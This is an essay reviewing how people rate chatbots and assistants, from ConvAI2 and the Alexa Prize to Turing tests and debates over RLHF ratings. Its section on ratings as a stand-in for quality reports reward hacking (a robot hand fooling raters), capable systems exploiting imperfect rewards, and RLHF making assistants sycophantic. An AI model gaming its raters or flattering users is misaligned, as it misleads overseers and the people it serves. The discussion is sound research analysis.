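ConvAI2, the 2018 contest in which a nonsense sentence beat every entry on F1, awarded its main prize based on human ratings. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chatted with a chatbot for four to six turns each, with both sides playing invented characters. They then answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. Dinan and colleagues collected 100 ratings for each chatbot.

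Hugging Face's entry had led on all three automatic scores, but the workers gave it an average of only 2.68. Lost in Conversation won the contest with an average of 3.11, while people doing the same task averaged 3.48. The workers never rated the chatbots that did badly on the automatic scores, because the organisers invited only the top seven teams. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) point out that such a filter may remove the system people would have liked best.

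The organisers didn't understand the result at first, because Lost in Conversation reused its own replies more often than Hugging Face's entry and its vocabulary was no richer. They therefore rated a sample of the conversations themselves, without knowing which chatbot was which, and wrote comments. They often complained that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. In 100 logged conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "where" 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. The organisers call this explanation tentative, and they are right to, since the two chatbots differed in many other ways. A proper test would remove some of the questions from the same chatbot and have people rate it again.

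The second round of ratings also showed how much individual raters differ:

| Rater | Hugging Face | Lost in Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 2.80 | 3.29 |
| First organiser | 2.47 | 2.78 |
| Second organiser | 2.00 | 2.71 |

Everyone preferred the same chatbot, but both organisers gave it a lower score than the workers gave the other one. If a different rater had scored each chatbot, the ranking could have been reversed.

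The contest had a second group of raters, volunteers who chatted through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. They were more like the people who would use a chatbot, and they tended to give lower scores than the paid workers. But many of their conversations were senseless or offensive. One person typed "Bye" over and over, with little else, and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, while another had a pleasant exchange about dogs and gave it 4. Dinan and colleagues had no systematic way to separate serious conversations from the rest, so they discarded all the volunteers' ratings.

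That was probably the right decision for awarding a prize, but it left only people who were paid to chat. The short conversations also limited the result. The winning chatbot repeated itself, and the organisers note that users of a real product might tire of this, but that workers would hardly notice it in a few turns.

### Five ways to compare the same chatbots

The rating method can change the results even when all the raters come from a single pool of paid workers. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) tested five methods on four closely related chatbots. The main chatbot was a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on Reddit discussions, fine-tuned it on conversations written for the purpose, and set a minimum reply length. The other three each lacked one of these advantages: one had no minimum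 length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had no fine-tuning.

In the turn-by-turn method, a worker chats and sees two replies at every turn, one from each of two chatbots. The worker picks the better reply, and the conversation continues from it. In the whole-conversation method, a worker reads two finished conversations and picks the better speaker. The researchers ran this method twice, first with conversations between a chatbot and a person, then with conversations between a chatbot and a copy of itself. For the last two methods, a worker talks to a single chatbot, marks each reply as good or not, and gives a score from 1 to 5 at the end.

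Workers answered three questions with each method: which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human, and which was more interesting. The table gives the full model's win rate on the first two.

| Full model against | Question | Turn by turn | Whole conversations | Chatbot with itself | Each reply marked | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version without fine-tuning | More human | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
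| Version without fine-tuning | Preferred | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Version without minimum length | More human | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Version without minimum length | Preferred | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Small version | More human | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| Small version | Preferred | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |

The most striking result is in the first row. Judged turn by turn, the fine-tuned model sounded more human than the untuned one in 93% of conversations, but it won only 54% of the time when workers compared whole conversations. The second figure is based on at least 191 ratings, so its margin of error is up to about seven points either way. A researcher who only compared whole conversations would therefore report no clear difference, rather than the large win found by judging turn by turn.

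Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. The 93% is the share of conversations in which the fine-tuned model won most of the turns, excluding the opening reply. It won 84% of those turns individually. If the turns were independent, a model with an 84% chance of winning each one would win at least three out of five about 97% of the time, so counting by majority makes a strong lead look larger. Counting individual turns still leaves a large gap between 84% and 54%.

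Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone taking part in the conversation but less obvious to someone reading it afterwards. This seems plausible, although they didn't test it. The turn-by-turn method also shows the rater both replies to the same message, so the rater compares them in the same context. When the chatbots are rated in separate conversations, a patient person may steer a weak one back on course and make it look better than it is.

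However, the turn-by-turn method was not the best in general. It could barely separate the full model from the small one, a comparison where the score given at the end of the conversation did better. Averaging the five methods wouldn't give the true answer, because they measure slightly different things. The researchers tried mixing turn-by-turn and whole-conversation ratings in a ratio of one to five. The mix did reasonably well on all three comparisons but rarely did better than the best single method.

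Their way of judging the "best" method is also a problem, because they expected the full model to be better and gave credit to methods that favoured it by a wide margin. That is reasonable for the comparison with the untuned version, which did reply less sensibly, but much less clear for reply length. Workers strongly favoured the version with longer replies when they compared the two side by side, but only slightly when they rated one at a time. Side-by-side comparison may have helped workers notice that the longer replies were more informative, or it may just have drawn attention to length. A method that exaggerates an irrelevant difference would look more sensitive by this standard.

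In their written reasons, workers who chose the longer replies used words like "detailed", while those who chose the shorter ones used words like "simple" and "direct". The second group also wrote slightly shorter reasons, averaging 7.7 words against 8.9. So some people apparently prefer brevity, and their share of the rater pool would affect which chatbot wins.

### Openings, endings and different days

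Smith and colleagues also found that in the first turn or two of a conversation, the full model's win rates were often close to or below 50%. On the opening reply, workers preferred the small version 74% of the time, apparently because it said "Hi" or "Hello" more often. This had nothing to do with the quality of the conversation that followed, so they dropped the opening from their main figures. Scoring only one reply per conversation could easily have put the wrong chatbot ahead.

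The researchers used workers' marks on individual replies to predict the workers' final scores, and later replies generally had more influence. They suspect recency bias, meaning that people remember the last few messages best. If so, a chatbot that recovered from a bad start would score higher than one that made the same mistakes at the end. But later replies may also deserve more weight, since a chatbot can only contradict itself or repeat a story after it has already said something.

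When workers rated one chatbot at a time, scores also depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different people were working. The researchers dealt with this by running all four chatbots at the same time. This is simple and fairly effective, but it means a new chatbot's score of 4.2 can't be compared with the 4.0 that someone else published last year, so each laboratory has to rate the old system again alongside its own. Pairwise comparisons also require rating the old system again.

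Experts can also rate chatbots. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts and crowdworkers favoured the same models, but the experts agreed with each other more and separated the models more clearly. However, experts are harder to recruit, and neither group is necessarily a chatbot's audience. The obvious alternative is to collect ratings from people who talk to a chatbot because they want to, if a company can find enough of them.

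### Ratings from Alexa's users

Amazon collected human ratings of chatbots through a contest called the Alexa Prize. It announced the contest in September 2016, according to *Conversational AI* (2018), an account by the organisers. University teams built chatbots, which Amazon called socialbots, and anyone with an Alexa device could ask to chat with one. Alexa picked a socialbot at random without naming it. Afterwards it asked users to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports more than a million conversations and hundreds of thousands of ratings.

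This solved the problem of artificial conversations, but the ratings were very noisy. Their standard deviation was 1.5 stars, higher than the 1.4 it would have been if users had picked each number of stars equally often. The researchers also found quite low agreement between users. One person might give five stars because the socialbot was funny, while another might mark it down for not knowing much.

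Amazon had enough ratings to average out most of this noise, but differences between groups of raters remained. The average rating was 3.0 among all users, 2.8 among users who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice, and 2.4 among more than 2,000 recruited raters, whom Amazon asked to focus on how engaging the conversation was. Yet the recruited raters largely agreed with ordinary users on which socialbots were better. The researchers report a correlation of 0.93 in one place and 0.90 in another.

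Ji and colleagues describe what seems to be the same result, a correlation of 0.93 and scores 20% lower, as a comparison between ordinary users and experts who were volunteer Amazon employees. Venkatesh and colleagues describe the recruited raters simply as Alexa users. The difference matters somewhat because agreement with independent experts would be better evidence than agreement with more Alexa users who had received different instructions. Ji and colleagues also object that Amazon released neither the data nor the number of judgements behind the correlation, so no one outside the company could check it.

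The figure, whose exact value is uncertain, compares averages for whole socialbots. Ratings of individual conversations were much harder to predict. Predictions from a model trained on 60,000 conversations had a correlation of only 0.35 with the actual ratings.

Amazon also combined several measures, including the length of conversations and the share of incoherent replies, into one score for each socialbot. The score had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings. The researchers call that strong, but in their example of how the score worked, user ratings were one of its ten components, which guaranteed some correlation.

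### Catching careless raters with a broken chatbot

Ji and colleagues thought that the ConvAI2 organisers had given up too easily, and that good quality control could make ratings of live conversations reliable. They gave each worker a deliberately terrible chatbot to rate. The usual check is to include a few conversations that any attentive worker would rate highly, but a worker who gives everything a high score without reading passes that check.

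Their procedure ran as follows:

1. A worker holds six conversations in random order, five with ordinary chatbots and one with the broken one.
2. The broken chatbot replies with random lines from its training data, and replaces part of each line with words from somewhere else.
3. After each conversation, the worker rates seven statements, such as whether the chatbot was fun or repetitive, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).
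4. A statistical test checks whether the worker rated the broken chatbot lower than the others. If the difference could easily be chance (a *p*-value of 0.05 or more), the researchers discard all of that worker's ratings.
5. They convert the remaining ratings to a common scale.

The last step deals with harsh and lenient raters. For each worker,

standardized rating = (rating − the worker's average) / the worker's standard deviation

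so if someone's ratings average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, an 80 becomes 1. For a harsher worker with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, a 60 also becomes 1. This would have removed most of the differences in level between the ConvAI2 raters, although it only works if each person rates several chatbots.

The check removed 30% of workers in the first run (173 of 249 passed) and 44% in an identical second run (139 of 248 passed). These workers couldn't, or didn't bother to, distinguish ordinary chatbots from one that produced nonsense. They spent slightly longer on each conversation than those who passed, so a filter for suspiciously fast work would have missed many of them. Pairs of workers who passed agreed fairly well, with correlations most often between 0.6 and 0.7, while agreement among those who failed was close to random.

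Overall scores for ten chatbots barely changed between the two runs, with a correlation of 0.969. The ratings came from anonymous workers who chose their own topics, and they were more reliable than those of a contest that had to throw its live ratings away.

Ji and colleagues also compared several automatic metrics with their more repeatable ratings, which helps show whether the metrics had looked bad only because the human ratings were noisy. BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.88, so it ranked the chatbots in nearly the reverse order. With only ten chatbots the exact figure means little, but noisy ratings clearly weren't the only reason BLEU had looked bad.

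The correlation of 0.969 is less informative about close comparisons, because the ten chatbots ranged from fairly good systems to older ones that workers found dull and repetitive. The researchers tested all 45 pairs of chatbots for a significant difference. The two runs led to the same conclusion for 82% to 84% of pairs, depending on how strict the test was, so repeating the study changed the conclusion for seven or eight pairs.

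Ratings can be repeatable without being valid. Both runs used the same website, statements and filter, so they would share any bias of Mechanical Turk workers. The broken chatbot only identifies people who fail to notice nonsense. It doesn't test how well they judge two competent systems, which is the harder task with better chatbots.

### Counting specific faults

Another way to make ratings more meaningful is to ask raters for less judgement. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) proposed ABC-Eval in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Raters answer yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether the chatbot contradicts itself, ignores what the user just said, gets a fact wrong, or reacts appropriately to someone's feelings. There are 16 of these labels, and a chatbot's score on each is the share of its replies that have it.

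Raters first had to work through three practice conversations for each group of labels, and they saw an explanation of each mistake. Anyone who made more than one or two mistakes on the third conversation couldn't continue. This check is stricter than the broken chatbot because it tests whether raters understand the particular label, but it requires an agreed right answer. Researchers can provide one much more easily for "contradicts something it said earlier" than for "enjoyable".

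The researchers tested ABC-Eval on 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging about 30 turns. Experienced annotators from the company Surge rated each conversation using the new yes-or-no labels, 1-to-5 scores for each reply and for the whole conversation, and pairwise comparisons. A second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations. Annotators agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on the other ratings, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

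The labels could also detect smaller differences between chatbots. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the rate of self-contradiction separated five of the six possible pairs. Scores from 1 to 5 for consistency over the whole conversation separated two pairs, and pairwise comparisons of consistency separated one. Smith and colleagues, however, found that pairwise comparisons were best at detecting some differences. The two studies used different chatbots, and one used much longer conversations, so both findings may be correct for the chatbots and conversations studied.

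To find out which faults mattered, Finch and colleagues checked how well each label predicted the overall quality scores given by the students who had held the conversations. Violations of common sense, failures of empathy, irrelevant replies and self-contradictions were among the best predictors. Labels for factual knowledge, including factual errors, were poor predictors. This may be because some of the chatbots rarely made factual errors, which left little to predict from. Students enjoying a chat may also not have checked the facts or cared about them, in which case the overall quality score didn't measure accuracy.

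ABC-Eval is slow. Labelling a conversation took a median of 15.2 minutes, compared with 4.4 for a pairwise comparison and 2.8 for a set of scores on the whole conversation. It also can't replace an overall judgement, because someone has to decide how to weigh contradictions against displays of empathy. Finch and colleagues recommend scores from 1 to 5 for overall quality, with the ABC-Eval labels used to explain those scores.

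The evidence covers only four chatbots and one rater pool. The researchers had planned to repeat the study with students and Mechanical Turk workers but ran out of time. The list of faults is also specific to its period. Common-sense errors appeared in roughly 15% to 20% of replies then, and a newer system that almost never makes them would need a new list.

### The Turing test

The oldest human test of a chatbot is whether it can pass for a person. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden partners, a human and a machine, and has to say which is the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. The test seems to avoid the problems of rating scales because every verdict is either right or wrong.

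Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator talked to both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The researchers told some of the language models to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They told others little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human, which would be 50% if they were guessing.

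| System | All games | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing the character | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% | 17% | 25% |

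When GPT-4.5 had the right instructions, interrogators picked it as the human nearly three times as often as they picked the real person. The results still depended on who the raters were. Students were better than the other raters at spotting every machine, and the 20-point difference for LLaMa is larger than many published differences between chatbots. The university's news release suggests that this was because students had more in common with each other and could ask about campus life.

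*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version, adds an experiment to address the objection that five-minute conversations are too short. Another 205 Prolific workers played for 15 minutes, with the newer GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was also picked as the human at least 50% of the time.

Other results since then are mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. That is what guessing would produce, although with so few games the judges' true accuracy could be as high as two in three.

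In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), by contrast, people in group chats told humans from machines with 72% accuracy. The machines' messages were more than three times as long as the humans', which must have helped. In spoken conversations, human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right 73% of the time. So machines can now pass as human in short text conversations when someone has told them how to behave, but not in every setting.

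The link between passing and a system's ability is much less clear. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when its instructions changed, even though its knowledge and reasoning stayed the same. Interrogators mostly made small talk and cited linguistic style most often as a reason for their verdicts. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from people who noticed that one partner didn't know something an AI would know. A model therefore does better if it hides some of its knowledge. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

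Venkatesh and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2018, when they rejected the Turing test for the Alexa Prize. They argued that a chatbot can be good company without talking like a person, that the test rewards plausible replies with little content, and that judges should evaluate the conversation instead of trying to identify the machine. These objections start to matter in practice once a system passes the test. If a model's win rate against real people rises from 73% to 80%, it has become more convincing as a human, but users have no reason to expect better conversation from it, let alone better help.

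GPT-4o and ELIZA, at the bottom of the table, are another example. Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between them, even though GPT-4o can write working code and explain a contract, while ELIZA mostly turned people's statements back into questions.

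## Four views of what this history predicts

Researchers disagree about how far to trust human ratings. The stand-in view is that helpfulness ratings are another imperfect substitute for quality, and will fail as the learned metrics did once developers train assistants to earn high ratings. The standard view is that the metrics were meant to copy human judgement, so their failure is not evidence against it. The pluralist view is that raters often disagree because they want different things, and that averaging their ratings hides this. The measurement view is that researchers should show that a rating reflects a preference before relying on it.

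Most of the people who hold these views were writing about RLHF or human labelling in general, so applying their arguments to the chatbot record takes some inference. Several hold more than one view.

### Ratings as one more stand-in for quality

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) argues for the stand-in view in detail. A reward model learns what people approve of, which is slightly different from what benefits them. The difference hardly matters for most ordinary answers. But training searches for answers with unusually high rewards, and people will approve of some of those without benefiting from them.

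One example is a robotic hand trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image of the scene and couldn't tell whether the hand was holding the object or just in front of it, so the hand learned to move into their line of sight. The raters were probably honest and attentive, and additional raters would have made the same mistake.

Casper and colleagues call some problems with RLHF tractable, meaning that better methods could fix them within RLHF. These include careless raters and unrepresentative rater pools. They call others fundamental, including the fact that people can be misled and can't judge difficult work well. They cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that in complex settings almost any imperfect reward can be exploited,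 and experiments in which more capable systems exploited imperfect rewards more. If that holds for assistants, the problem will get worse as models improve.

They add that developers usually test a reward model by training an assistant on it and asking people to rate the result. The test uses the same kind of human approval as the training, so both tend to fail in the same places. Researchers discovered that BLEU was a poor chatbot metric by comparing it with human ratings, but an assistant that has learned to please raters will score well on such ratings.

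Casper and colleagues still recommend RLHF as one of several safety measures that should fail in different ways. They credit it with reducing the exploitation of rewards that programmers write by hand.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that RLHF produces sycophantic assistants, which tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. Their conversations then supply preference data for the next generation of models, passing the habit on. The paper calls this a structural failure rather than a technical bug, and reports signs of it in two leading models when users pressure them. If this is right, collecting more user ratings could make the problem worse.

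### ADEM and a reward model compared

The closest link between the chatbot record and today's assistants is the reward model, which does much the same job as ADEM. Both take a conversation and a reply, and predict how a person would judge the reply. The best-documented early reward model for a general assistant is the one for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF before it released ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in enough detail to compare it with ADEM.

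| | ADEM | InstructGPT's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Conversation, reference reply, system's reply | Prompt and answer |
| Human data | One score from 1 to 5 for most of 4,104 replies | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for each of about 33,000 prompts |
| Raters | Mechanical Turk workers | About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test |
| Training goal | A small squared difference from the human score | A higher score for the answer the rater preferred |
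| Result on new data | Correlation of 0.43 with human scores | Picked the preferred answer in 72% of pairs, or 70% with unfamiliar raters |
| Purpose | Comparing chatbots | Training an assistant |

The reward model had far more data. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But its task was harder in one respect, because it had no reference reply to compare with.

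Both teams defined quality in nearly the same way. Lowe and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a chatbot is good if people score its replies highly for appropriateness. Ouyang and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, but their main measure was which answers their raters preferred. Lowe and colleagues had warned that this kind of definition reproduces the raters' biases. People often give high scores to generic replies, which suit many conversations, so a model trained to predict those scores will also score generic replies highly.

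Ryan Lowe worked on both dialogue metrics and training models on human feedback. He co-wrote the 2016 study of BLEU, led the work on ADEM, and helped develop MAUDE, one of the learned metrics that Deriu and colleagues later broke by training a chatbot on them. At OpenAI he co-wrote Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which trained a model on comparisons between summaries. He was then one of the two team leads on InstructGPT.

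Lowe's writing about ADEM fits the standard view better than the stand-in view. In his retrospective for ML Retrospectives, he blamed a small and biased dataset, questioned whether a 1-to-5 scale was right given how differently people use one, and made a better dataset the highest priority. On a personal webpage from around 2020, when he was already at OpenAI, he advised against using ADEM but suspected that its methods "could be improved upon and scaled up". InstructGPT's reward model had more data, screened raters and rankings instead of scores, which address most of the faults he listed. However, he doesn't mention RLHF in either text, and the InstructGPT paper's related-work section cites earlier uses of human feedback to train dialogue systems, but not ADEM. So it would be too strong to call InstructGPT a deliberate second attempt at ADEM.

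The resemblance that worries people who hold the stand-in view is in how developers use the reward model. RLHF rewards the assistant for high scores, in the same kind of loop that reduced BlenderBot to fixed replies. One difference is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which InstructGPT's training subtracted from the reward:

reward after penalty = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log( P_new(*y* | *x*) / P_start(*y* | *x*) )

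Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is again the reward model's score, P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the new and starting models give to answer *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model would produce a piece of gibberish once in a billion attempts and the new model always produces it, the penalty is about 20.7β. This is why the penalty works well against the kind of collapse BlenderBot suffered. According to Casper and colleagues, language models trained without it often end up writing nonsense.

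The penalty is much weaker against faults that the starting model already had. If the starting model sounded overconfident in a third of its answers, and the new model gives only those answers in the same relative proportions, the penalty is only β log 3, or about 1.1β. Even a slight preference for confidence among raters might outweigh it.

Another difference is that developers can collect fresh ratings as the assistant changes. ADEM did badly on chatbots whose replies it hadn't seen, and a reward model has a similar problem whenever training leads the assistant to write new kinds of answer. New ratings of those answers can correct this. Ouyang and colleagues say the cycle of rating and retraining can continue indefinitely, although most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues doubt that fresh ratings fully solve the problem.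 Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the answers people see, while features it underrates disappear, so raters get fewer chances to show that they would have preferred something else.

### Human judgement as the standard

People who hold the standard view start from how researchers found that the chatbot metrics were bad. BLEU gave high scores to replies people disliked, and ADEM scored people's favourite replies no better than average. In each case human judgement was right and the metric wrong, practically by definition. Stiennon and colleagues made this argument about summaries in 2020. They described ROUGE, the word-overlap score, as a rough proxy for what researchers care about, and trained on human preferences instead.

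Ouyang and colleagues have the best evidence that this works. Their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Because these raters had also supplied the training data, the researchers hired a separate group who had not, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the text. If InstructGPT had merely learned to flatter its raters, we would expect less improvement in these tasks.

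Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on two large collections of academic language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT in 78% and 79% of comparisons. They think this is partly because researchers who build academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classifying text or answering questions. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. On this argument, avoiding human judgement also has a drawback, because developers who rely on automatic scores will improve what those scores can measure.

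In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to ranking models. They built a public website where visitors type any request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. They argue that tests with fixed questions and known answers can leak into training data and leave out open-ended requests, and that for many complex tasks no one can establish a correct answer. They chose comparisons over scores because a large and changing public could not learn to apply one grading scheme consistently.

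They accept that individual votes are noisy, but expect large numbers to compensate. If a model wins a share *p* of *n* independent votes, the standard error of that share is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With evenly matched models, the standard error of a win rate is 5 percentage points for 100 votes, about as many as a chatbot contest could collect, and 0.6 points for 8,000, the average number of votes per model on Chatbot Arena by January 2024. Random mistakes also don't change which model is ahead. Suppose careful voters would prefer one model 70% of the time, but a fifth of all votes accidentally go to the model the voter didn't prefer. The better model then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, a smaller lead but still a clear one with enough votes. To check for problems worse than random mistakes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check a sample of answers. The public's votes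 matched the students' in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%.

Researchers can also use a public site to find out whether people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the site's votes to study how people's expectations rise over time. Voters don't know which model they are judging, and many of the models are fixed versions that are judged repeatedly over many months. If such a model starts to do worse against the same opponents, or gets more "both are bad" votes, either the voters or their requests must have changed.

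Supporters of the standard view make fairly modest claims for their ratings. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as following the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and note that a rater may misread what the user wanted. Chiang and colleagues expect their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and say their work measures helpfulness and leaves out safety. These limits concern whom developers ask and what they ask about, and developers could in principle fix them by asking more people.

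### Disagreement as information

People who hold the pluralist view think asking more people won't help if researchers then average the answers. Aroyo and Welty made this case in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), before anyone trained assistants on ratings. They had asked people to read sentences from medical texts and choose the relation between two highlighted terms, such as a drug and a disease. They concluded that "disagreement is not noise but signal", although researchers normally treat disagreement on such tasks as a sign of poor work.

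Two of their sentences mention antibiotics and typhus. The first calls antibiotics the first-line treatment, and everyone chose "treats". The second says that DDT was used to control the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply, and the choices varied. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage wouldn't matter, but the sentence doesn't state it. The disagreement was a correct sign that the second sentence was unclear, and a majority vote would have made the two sentences look the same.

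Their method keeps the whole pattern of answers:

1. Around 15 people label each sentence, and may choose more than one relation.
2. The researchers count how many people chose each relation. For one sentence, all 13 choices were "symptom". For another, five were "causes", four "side effect", three "manifestation", two "symptom" and one "associated with".
3. They compare each person's choices with everyone else's, leaving out the least clear sentences so as not to punish people for an ambiguous text.
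4. They treat someone as unreliable only if that person keeps disagreeing with the crowd and doesn't usually agree with any other individual either.

The last step matters because it allows for a minority who consistently hold a different opinion. Simply filtering out people who often disagree with the majority would remove them.

Aroyo and Welty also criticize the usual remedy for disagreement, writing more detailed instructions. They found that this raised agreement without improving the labels, which they call "perfuming the agreement scores". In one project, the guidelines required people to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her leaving to get away from the city. Using experts didn't solve the problem either. They were about as accurate as the crowd overall, and sometimes marked a relation that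 they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't express.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, extend the argument to assistants. They object that RLHF fits a model to an average preference and so treats variation between people as noise. They describe three alternatives. If a user asks whether to rent or buy a home, an "Overton pluralistic" assistant sets out all the reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable.) A steerable assistant answers from whichever perspective the user chooses, such as that of someone who hates debt. A distributionally pluralistic assistant, asked many times, recommends renting as often as people in a chosen population would.

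They also propose changing how developers score answers. Instead of one reward for everyone, a developer could estimate how much each member of a representative jury would like an answer, and then combine those estimates with an explicit formula:

*w* = ( (1/*n*) × Σ *j*ᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here *j*ᵢ is the score from juror *i*, *n* is the number of jurors, and α sets how much weight the developer gives to the least satisfied jurors. With α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead, and as α grows very large the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose three jurors give one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another answer 6, 6 and 6. The first answer scores higher on the ordinary average (6.3 against 6) but lower on the geometric mean (4.3 against 6) and the lowest score (1 against 6). Someone has to choose α, and Sorensen and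 colleagues want that choice to be visible, whereas a choice of this kind is implicit in ordinary RLHF.

Their experiments suggest that training for a single preference narrows what models express. They gave models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and compared the probability of each option with the share of people who chose it. The distance between a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's answers and Americans' answers, where 0 means identical, rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after the training that turned the model into an assistant. Nearly all the other models they tested also moved further away. A likely reason is that a model trained to predict text learns to give different answers in proportion to how often people give them, while a model trained to maximize a reward does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer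 answer B, for example, always giving A earns the most reward.

However, it isn't obvious that an assistant should do so. Sorensen and colleagues point out that matching a population would reproduce its harmful opinions too, and that listing every view can create false balance. Estimating each juror's preferences would also take a lot of data. They mainly argue that a developer should make these choices openly.

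The concern is still current. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven major conferences from 2020 to 2025, starting from more than 30,000 records, to study how labelling practices create what they call a "consensus trap". They argue that looking for a single correct label means treating human disagreement as a technical fault, when it is often important information about the labellers.

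### Whether a rating measures a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers should find out what ratings contain before deciding how to combine them. Pluralists want to represent diverse preferences and others want to average them, but both assume that each rating is a preference.

They base this on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers to several of them were barely related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and found that answers change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Most rating tasks for assistants have no such option, although a button for ties partly serves the same purpose.

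People also form preferences while answering, using whatever comes to mind. They react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which mean the same thing. They may also choose one option over another but then give the other a higher score. This second result applies directly to assistants because some projects collect choices and others collect scores, and the two methods could favour different answers even with the same raters.

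Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

| Type of response | What happens | Typical sign | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Very different ratings of the same trivial item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ratings change with wording or context | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
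| Measurement artifact | The task goes wrong, for example because the rater misreads it | Ratings that make sense only as confusion or a faulty question | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Ratings hold up over time and across wordings, and fit the rater's other views | Train on it, allowing for differences between people |

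They place these on a scale with no sharp boundaries. A constructed preference may still be useful. If someone would choose A over B in 75% of the contexts in which they could be asked, that is a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or a request is harmful.

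To tell the types apart, they recommend asking the same question twice, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the answers, and checking whether a person's ratings of related items are consistent. Each test relies on the idea that a real preference should stay the same despite changes that don't matter. Large projects could keep the cost manageable by testing only a small sample of items.

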